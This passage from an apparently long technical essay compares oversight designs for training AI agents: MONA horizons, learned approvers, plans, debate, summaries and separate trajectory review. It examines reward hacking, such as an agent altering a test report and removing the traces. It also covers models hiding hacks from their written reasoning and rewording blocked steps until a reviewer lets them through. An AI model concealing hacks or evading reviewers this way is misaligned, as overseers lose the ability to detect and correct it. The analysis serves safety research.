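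Instead of enlarging the step, a designer can let credit reach back over several small ones. Farquhar and colleagues call this *M-step myopia*:

$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{M}\gamma^{k}\,r^I_{i+k}+r^A_{i+M+1}\Big]$$

Here $r^I_{i+k}$ is the task's own reward $k$ steps ahead. The agent gets credit for these rewards up to $M$ steps ahead, and one approval just after them, $r^A_{i+M+1}$, stands in for everything later. (The sum has $M+1$ terms, but in the experiments a horizon of 1 means MONA.) The approver needs less foresight because part of the future has already happened by the time of the approval. But the approver therefore also sees results of the steps that will receive the credit.

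The horizon is a sharp cut-off, unlike a discount factor, which only makes later rewards count for less. The invented scores for the test-suite example show the difference:

| Rewards that count towards step 2 | Altering the report | Leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Steps 2 to 4 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Steps 2 to 4, with a discount factor of 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

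Extending the horizon from two steps to three shifts the incentive from the honest choice to the hack. Halving the value of each later reward doesn't prevent this.

Farquhar and colleagues measured the effect of the horizon in Camera Dropbox, the gridworld in which an agent can block a camera and push in a second box. Most runs used a 4 × 4 grid. The agent lost 0.01 points per move and had up to 50 moves per attempt. To get ideal approvals, the researchers worked out the best policy for a reward that the agent never saw, which gave 1 point for the first box and subtracted 1 for each additional box. The approval for each step depended on how well that policy would do after the step. They then added random noise to imitate a worse forecaster.

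Longer horizons led to hacking even with exact approvals. With noisier approvals, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with heavy noise, the agent did well without hacking at some horizon, but the researchers could identify that horizon only because they knew what the hack looked like.

With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it hacked less than when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost the value of a box. So a very poor forecast can be worse for safety than none. The noise was not biased towards the hack, and an approver who was systematically wrong about blocked cameras would presumably do more harm.

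Farquhar and colleagues expect that a longer horizon will generally improve performance and increase hacking, but there are exceptions. They construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly.

### Learned approvers

Most practical approvers would have to learn from examples, as Heath's approver for the same gridworld did. It saw only the number of moves so far, the board and the proposed move. It didn't need the history, because the board shows whether a box is blocking the camera. An approver of a coding agent seldom sees the current state so completely.

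| Training | Intended behaviour | Hacking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 11.9% | 0% | about 88% |

The last row isn't comparable with the others. The first two rows come from data the MONA team released, from runs of about a million moves. Heath's best run with a learned approver lasted 1,536 moves, or about 31 attempts if each one went to the 50-move limit. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack.

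Heath also found no hacking with the other learned approvers tried, including some with a horizon of four steps. But the longest of these runs lasted 3,072 moves, and Heath ran most settings only once. The approvers were simple classifiers, and their scores may have been too weak a signal to teach the agent anything. Training the agent with the same approvers for a million moves would show whether it eventually learns the task or the hack.

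A learned approver makes it practical to score every step, but it inherits any mistakes in its training examples, and an agent that trains against it for long enough may find others. Heath remarks that the approach brings the problem of oversight back in another form rather than solving it.

### A plan approved in advance

An approver can also review the steps together before any of them happens. The agent writes a plan, the approver scores it, and each later step gets a score for how well it fits the plan. In the test-suite example, the plan would list "skip unreliable tests" directly above "count skipped tests as passed". An approver could see the problem without reading a log or knowing any results, and whoever checks the later steps would need little more than the plan and the current step.

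This works only if the plan is specific. "Improve the test report" also covers the alteration, and nearly every later step will fit a plan that vague. Whether training encourages vague plans depends on whether later steps' scores count towards the plan. Suppose a precise plan scores 0.8 and the three steps after it score 0.7 each, because work rarely goes exactly as planned. A vague plan scores 0.7, and its three steps score 1.0 each. With one-step credit, only the plan's own score counts, so training favours the precise plan by 0.8 to 0.7. If the later scores count too, training favours the vague plan by 3.7 to 2.9.

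The programming task from Farquhar and colleagues is the closest experiment, because there too the agent writes the standard its later work has to meet. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write trivial tests, and MONA didn't. Planning a long job is harder than writing ten tests, though, and the agent can't foresee everything the job will involve.

When something unexpected comes up, the agent has to ask for a change to the plan. A series of small changes can itself become a distributed plan. Comparing each new version with the company's original request, rather than the previous version, makes this easier to notice.

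A step can also match the wording of a plan and still break the plan. For example, a plan may allow the agent to skip unreliable tests, but an approver who sees only the plan and the step can't tell whether the skipped tests were unreliable. The approver also needs the test records.

### Explanations and debates

Another option is for the agent to tell the approver why it wants to take a step. This can help when the agent has learned something the approver doesn't know, such as that a server needs restarting. But training then also rewards the agent for being persuasive.

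Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns that the reasoning a model writes before it acts can leave out what really led to an answer, even though that reasoning isn't addressed to the approver. Training can make it less reliable. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained publicly available models on tasks with exploitable rewards. When they added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, a common way to keep training stable, the model learned to exploit the rewards while writing as if it were solving the problem honestly.

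Models also differ in how well they can control what appears in their reasoning. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on a benchmark of this skill than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

A second model could argue against the step. One reader of the MONA blog post imagined three models spending about 10,000 tokens on each action, with one arguing for it, one against it and one judging. Over 200 steps, that is 2 million tokens, about a tenth of what a judge would read if it reread the full history every time. But the opponent can only bring up the skipped tests if it has read about them, so the debaters have to do the reading instead of the judge.

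This may still be worthwhile because an opposing debater rewarded for finding faults has a reason to connect step 2 with step 1, and the judge then has to check only the line of the log that the debater quotes. But if the reward depends on whether the run later went wrong, the debater will learn to argue from outcomes, and the judge's scores will start to reflect those outcomes.

Another reader thought the debaters and the judge should be copies of the agent, unless the copies might collude. That reader also argued that an agent can mislead a person more easily about the result of a weeks-long task than about a single step. Shah thought an ordinary human overseer, or perhaps a language model, would be enough for a fairly weak agent, without any debate.

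### A summary with the full record behind it

An approver can also work from a running summary of the history and open the full record only for doubtful steps. In the earlier 200-step example, opening the full record for one step in 20 would raise the approver's total reading from 600,000 tokens to about 1.6 million, still far below the 20.1 million for rereading the full record at every step.

It is hard to tell which steps are doubtful. If the summary leaves out the skipped tests, step 2 looks like tidying up, and the approver has no reason to open the record. It is safer to choose by type of action, so that the approver reads the full record for any change to tests, logs, reports or permissions, however innocent it looks. Doing the same for a few randomly chosen steps would help to catch what those rules miss.

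Inspect supports rules of this kind. A user can send all shell and Python commands to a person and let the software approve the rest. An approver can also *escalate* a call, passing it to the next approver. In an example from UK AISI, a program checks each shell command against a list of allowed ones and can pass doubtful cases to a person.

Inspect gives the function that decides on approval the model's message, the proposed tool call, a formatted view of that call, and the chat messages so far. A program or model acting as approver can therefore use the conversation history, but not the result of the call, which hasn't run yet. It sees files and records only if they appear in the conversation or if the tool's developer adds them to the view, for example by showing the text around a proposed edit. A person at the standard prompt may see much less, since Inspect displays the function and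 its arguments by default, but developers who write their own approver or interface can use the history too.

Who writes the summary also matters. In the loan task, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to slant its summaries, whereas under MONA they stayed neutral. This suggests that an agent can write its own summaries as long as it isn't rewarded for the later approvals they help it get. Someone still has to check the summaries for accuracy, because MONA doesn't stop the agent from leaving things out. A separate model that isn't rewarded for the agent's approvals would have less reason to slant the summary, but could still omit an important fact by accident.

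### Review that never sets a reward

A company can use two reviewers so that no single approver has to both recognize bad plans and ignore results. The first sees the history but not later results, and scores each step for training. The second reads the whole trajectory, including how it ended, and can block a step, stop the agent or start an investigation. Training never uses the second reviewer's verdict.

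The two demands about context then no longer conflict. The second reviewer can use any evidence that helps to recognize a plan, including outcomes, because the reason to hide outcomes is their effect on what training reinforces, and this reviewer's opinion is not used in training. In the test-suite example, the second reviewer could read the altered report next to the edited code, block the message saying that everything passes and call in a programmer, without changing the score of any of the four steps.

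But the second reviewer doesn't make up for bad scores from the first. If the first reviewer doesn't know about the skipped tests and scores the alteration 0.7, training keeps teaching the agent to alter the report, and the second reviewer has to catch it every time. If the agent alters the report in 2,000 of 10,000 attempts and the second reviewer catches 90% of these, 200 get through. The reviewer who sets the reward therefore needs to see the history too.

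Even a complete record may not reveal what the agent was trying to do. *Misalignment classifiers* gives the example of two agents that fail the same test, one by mistake and the other on purpose. The difference hardly matters for blocking the message in step 4, because the report is wrong either way, but it matters a lot when the company decides whether the agent needs retraining.

### How verdicts get back into training

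A block can change the reward indirectly even when the reward formula leaves out the reviewer's verdict. Suppose trainers use ordinary reinforcement learning and a blocked run earns nothing. An alteration earns 3 points if it isn't blocked. The reviewer blocks an open alteration half the time, so it earns 1.5 on average, and a concealed one 5% of the time, so it earns 2.85. The honest choice earns 1. Training therefore favours the concealed alteration because it earns the most on average. One-step credit avoids this if the blocked step keeps the score the first reviewer gave it.

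Discarding the runs that a reviewer has flagged causes a similar leak, even with one-step credit, because the schemes that escape notice stay in the training data. To see how large the effect is, let $P(\text{keep}\mid s,a)$ be the chance that a run stays in the data after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected push on the policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{keep}}\;r^A(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{keep}\mid s,a)\;r^A(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

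Training behaves as if the step's score were its approval multiplied by its chance of surviving the filter. That chance depends on everything that happens later in the run. With the scores from the earlier example of late blame, where the first reviewer missed the significance of the alteration:

| Choice at step 2 | Approval | Chance of surviving the filter | Effective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the report alone | 0.60 | 100% | 0.60 |
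| Alter it openly | 0.70 | 50% | 0.35 |
| Alter it and remove the traces | 0.68 | 95% | 0.65 |

In one Google training run, something that monitors rely on accidentally entered the reward. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning, and they give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write there.

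Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that during the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged progress by the wording alone would have seen a large improvement.

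The Google run was small and didn't feed into any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't act on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it in Google's run. The increase in hacking may have had other causes. A filter could have a weaker effect, because it works by selecting runs, while Google's penalty acted on the reasoning directly.

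Retraining a model after a bad review is a slower leak. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* imagines developers whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90% of the time, and who have a test that 90% of aligned models pass. Suppose that 90% of misaligned models fail it. If the developers keep trying new ideas until a model passes, the two ways of passing are equally likely:

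$$0.1\times0.9=0.09\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\times0.1=0.09.$$

The model they end up with has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. If they instead train a model to pass, it may learn to pass whether or not it is aligned, and the chance stays near 10%.

The same post also describes a much worse possibility. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

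With the first set of numbers, the developers would need five or six attempts on average. If each attempt starts fresh with a different idea, the number of attempts doesn't affect the 50%. But if developers keep adjusting one model and retain the changes that reduce flags, they are training against the reviewer by hand. A company that investigates, retrains and reviews again every week could end up doing this without intending to.

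*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, objects that training and testing are not as separate as the post suggests. Ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment, so developers have to choose which to train on and which to keep for testing. That choice affects how well they can measure alignment afterwards. For trajectory review, a company could keep one group of reviewers whose verdicts never prompt retraining, and use those verdicts to check whether other reviewers are flagging less because behaviour has improved.

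An agent can also learn from a block within a single run. When an Inspect approver rejects a call, the model is told and can try again. For agents that run their own loop, three rejected responses in a row end the attempt. If a reworded version of a bad step had a 10% chance of getting past the reviewer each time, at least one of three tries would succeed about 27% of the time. Inspect is for testing models, not training them, but the same would happen in a training run that let the agent retry. If a first reviewer then gave the successful wording a high score, the agent would become more likely to use it on the first try in later runs.

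### How the designs compare

Researchers have tried four of the nine designs in training, all in small settings. The other five have only been proposed for training, although developers already use versions of some of them to approve actions as they happen.

| Design | What the approver sees | What enters the reward | Main problem it addresses | Where it fails | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
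| Immediate result | History and the state just after the step | Score for the step | Simple mistakes | Long steps and misleading first results | Proposed |
| No later outcomes | History only | Score for the step | Outcome bias | Poor forecasts, memories of past runs | Tested in two-step tasks |
| Decoupled approval | History and an action the agent may not take | Score for that action | Tampering with the score | Tampering that favours particular actions | Tested in a simulated 3D world |
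| Larger steps or *M*-step horizon | A group of actions, or the state after several steps | One score for the group, or rewards over several steps | Harm spread over neighbouring steps, or weak foresight | Hacks that fit within the step or horizon | Horizons tested in a gridworld, larger steps proposed |
| Learned approver | Whatever its designers feed it | Its predicted score | Cost of human approval | Wrong labels, exploitable errors | Short pilot runs in a gridworld |
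| Plan approved in advance | The plan, then each step beside it | Scores for the plan and for keeping to it | Seeing the combination early | Vague plans, gradual changes | Live use, proposed for training |
| Explanation or debate | The step with arguments about it | Score after the arguments | Facts the approver doesn't know | Persuasion, collusion | Proposed |
| Summary plus full record | A summary, and the history of doubtful steps | Score for the step | Cost of reading | Omissions that make a step look harmless | Escalation in live use, proposed for training |
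| Separate trajectory review | Everything, including outcomes | Nothing from this review | Recognizing plans without rewarding results | Filtering, repeated retraining, bad step scores | Live blocking in use, separation untested in training |
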